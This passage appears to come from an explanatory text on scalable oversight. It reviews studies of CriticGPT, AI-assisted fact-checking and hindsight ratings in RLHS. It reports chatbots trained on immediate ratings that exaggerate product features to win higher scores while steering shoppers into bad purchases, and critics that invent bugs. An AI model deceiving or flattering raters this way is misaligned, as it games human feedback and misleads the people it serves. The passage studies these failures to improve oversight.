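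CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes did not know the software libraries.

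CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters far more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques covered more of the serious problems than people working alone, and the edited critiques had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's originals. The contractors often deleted its comments, which is some evidence against the worry that people accept whatever a critic says.

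Whether a critic helps overall depends on how many outputs are faulty to begin with. Let *f* be the share of outputs with a serious fault. Suppose that critiques raise the share of faulty outputs that raters catch by *c*, and the share of sound outputs that they wrongly fault by *a*. The share of correct verdicts then changes by

$$f c - (1-f)\,a$$

If *c* is 30 percentage points and *a* is 10, critiques raise accuracy by 10 points when half the outputs are faulty, but lower it by 2 points when a fifth are. Every program in OpenAI's two main test sets contained a known bug, so the tests could not measure how often a critique would lead people to reject sound code. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know what balance between caught bugs and false alarms is best for training.

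The critic was also tested on ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code, that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

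Some of that difference comes from selection, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers. Some may come from persuasion, and OpenAI did not report an independent check of whether the lower ratings were right. But the second raters found no serious problem in the other 76% of cases, so they were not simply deferring to the critic.

OpenAI also did not train a system on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code. The researchers call this the ideal test but say it was too expensive. They warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make training worse.

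### Verdicts and quotations

An AI critique is another record that a rater can misread. A rater who could not tell whether an answer was right must also decide whether the critique of it is right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if raters are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation, they might always defer to the assistant.

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues tests this objection well because different groups saw different parts of the same assistant's work. The table shows how often workers were right on the 280 difficult sentences, with separate figures for sentences where the assistant's own verdict was right and where it was wrong.

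| What workers saw | All sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others, given that the assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped people most when it was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A quotation leaves the conclusion to the rater, so it may still be useful when the assistant has drawn the wrong one. Software also checked that each quotation came word for word from the web page.

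Neither warnings nor a bonus solved the problem. The display labeled the verdict as a prediction that could be wrong, and workers were instructed to be critical. In a separate trial, workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. When the assistant was wrong, they still did worse with its reasoning and verdict than without help.

Showing workers two opposing arguments avoided this over-reliance but did not help. These workers saw one report arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not, and they were right 64.9% of the time. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and many may have ignored it.

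Over-reliance can also raise accuracy. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and the average unaided worker 75.1%, so a worker who copied every verdict would have done better than most. But the developer could then have used the assistant alone and saved the wages. People improve the results only on sentences where they are more accurate than the assistant. Using the assistant's verdicts where its confidence was high, and a majority vote of unaided people on the other 280 sentences, raised accuracy to 89.3%.

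Giving those people quotations raised the figure to 91.3%, but the aided ratings came later, when more workers had practice. In a final round with the same pool of workers, unaided people had improved so much that the combination reached 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. On the difficult sentences, these practised workers were right 74.1% of the time alone and 70.0% when they saw the assistant's full output, including its confidence. An aid that helps new raters may make experienced ones less accurate, so a company would have to keep testing it.

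All the aids made people slower. People took longest with raw search results, perhaps because they had to read everything themselves. The aids can also require a lot of computation. The team ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence to measure its confidence, and CriticGPT's search method sampled 28 critiques for each program. These figures come from the models of 2023 and 2024. A stronger assistant would be wrong less often, but its errors might be harder for a rater to recognise.

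### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

When someone rates advice, part of the outcome has not happened yet, so the rater has to forecast what will follow if the user acts on it. The advice itself influences that forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives an AI system an incentive to raise false hopes. In the hidden-installation example, by contrast, the failure had already occurred when the rater read the log.

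Write *x* for the advice, *a*(*x*) for what the user does after hearing it, and *U*(*s*, *a*) for how well that action turns out if the facts are *s*. In slightly simplified form, a rating given in advance follows

$$V_{\text{advance}}(x) = \sum_s b(s \mid x)\; U(s, a(x))$$

where *b* is what the person believes after hearing the advice. A rating given in hindsight follows

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(x) = \sum_s p(s)\; U(s, a(x))$$

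where *p* comes from reality or from a simulation that never saw the advice. In both formulas, advice matters because it changes what people do. Only in the first does it also change the estimate of the facts.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and, based on the chatbot's information, a cheap television has a 20% chance of having it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot exaggerates and convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%, the shopper buys the television and expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the average value in hindsight is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot says the resolution is uncertain, the shopper buys nothing, and the value is 0 both in advance and in hindsight. Exaggeration therefore gets a higher average rating than honesty only when the shopper gives the rating before learning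 the television's resolution.

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it estimated the chance at 40%, exaggeration would score −0.2 and honesty would still score higher. An estimate above 50% would reward the wrong advice, but the chatbot could not raise it above 50% by choosing more persuasive words.

Liang and colleagues built on this idea with a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer talked to two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop was better. In one version the customer judged the shops straight after deciding, and in the other only after learning whether the purchase met the stated requirement. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the consequences, so the training used no human ratings.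 The team trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each task.

In one test, training on immediate judgments raised simulated satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value to the customer fell to −0.71. Training with hindsight resulted in satisfaction of 0.41 and a true value of 0.18. To measure true value, the team scored a purchase at −1 if it failed the requirement, and otherwise divided the price of the cheapest suitable product by the price the customer paid.

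Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots, across ten scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
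| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one was leading them into much worse purchases. For that chatbot, first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of the decision. Learning the outcome changed people's ratings in the right direction, which is direct evidence that hindsight helps human raters when the information they have at the time of rating is misleading.

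The study is weaker evidence for simulated hindsight because participants learned the true outcome. They also shopped to meet an assigned requirement and risked none of their own money. To justify using an AI judge in training, the team showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people, and the judge agreed with the human majority every time. This result is encouraging, but a judge with only a 75% chance of agreeing with the majority on each scenario would still agree on all ten about 6% of the time.

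Hindsight can also be incomplete. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome showed the customer that the racks were adjustable, but would never have shown that the cheaper model had them too. The true value of the purchase was 770/950, or 0.81, so the customer overpaid without any visible disappointment.

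Advice with slow consequences needs a longer simulation. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation stops after *N* steps, the comparison between two outputs can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and the bracket is the range of possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.1 after 43. A shopper finds out about the racks in one step, but advice about a career or a medical treatment could take years to play out. The proof also does not cover errors in the simulation.

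The costs are modest for shopping. Participants received $1.10 for about five minutes, so 11,000 human comparisons would cost around $12,000 in pay. Simulating a full set of comparisons took more than two days of computing, with the judge running on four graphics processors. Waiting for real consequences would take much longer, and letting raters suffer from bad advice would often be unethical.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

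The table separates remedies that researchers have tested on people from those that are only proposals. Where a test used a weak standard of truth, the table gives the standard.

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Show the hidden state | Tested by Poelitz and colleagues: acceptance of wrong moves fell from 78% to 30% | People also rejected more correct moves |
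| Missing evidence | Extra camera angles | Proposed | More footage to watch |
| Missing evidence about consequences | Rate after learning the outcome | Tested by Liang and colleagues: ratings of a misleading chatbot fell from 3.74 to 2.65 | Can reward concealment of whatever hindsight leaves out |
| Sources hard to find | Search results and quotations | Tested by Jain and colleagues: accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, with no gain for practised workers | Slower ratings |
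| Filtering | Longer viewing | Tested by Kamali and colleagues: recognition of generated pictures rose from 72% to 82% | Fewer ratings per hour |
| Filtering | Answers split into claims | Tested by Shi and colleagues against older ratings: matches rose from 61.6% to 66.3% | 18 more seconds per comparison, and some distraction |
| Filtering | AI-written critiques | Tested by Saunders and colleagues: people found planted flaws 50% more often | Invented faults and, when the aid gives verdicts, over-reliance |
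| Filtering | Questions about late passages, or text that raters must uncover | Proposed | Raters may search for the answer or move the pointer without reading |
| Wrong inference | Training raters, or rewording the question | Tested by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in small groups, with mixed effects on trained agents | Fatigue and unintended shifts |
| Wrong inference | A "cannot tell" option | Offered in several studies, without a comparison group | Less data on ambiguous cases |
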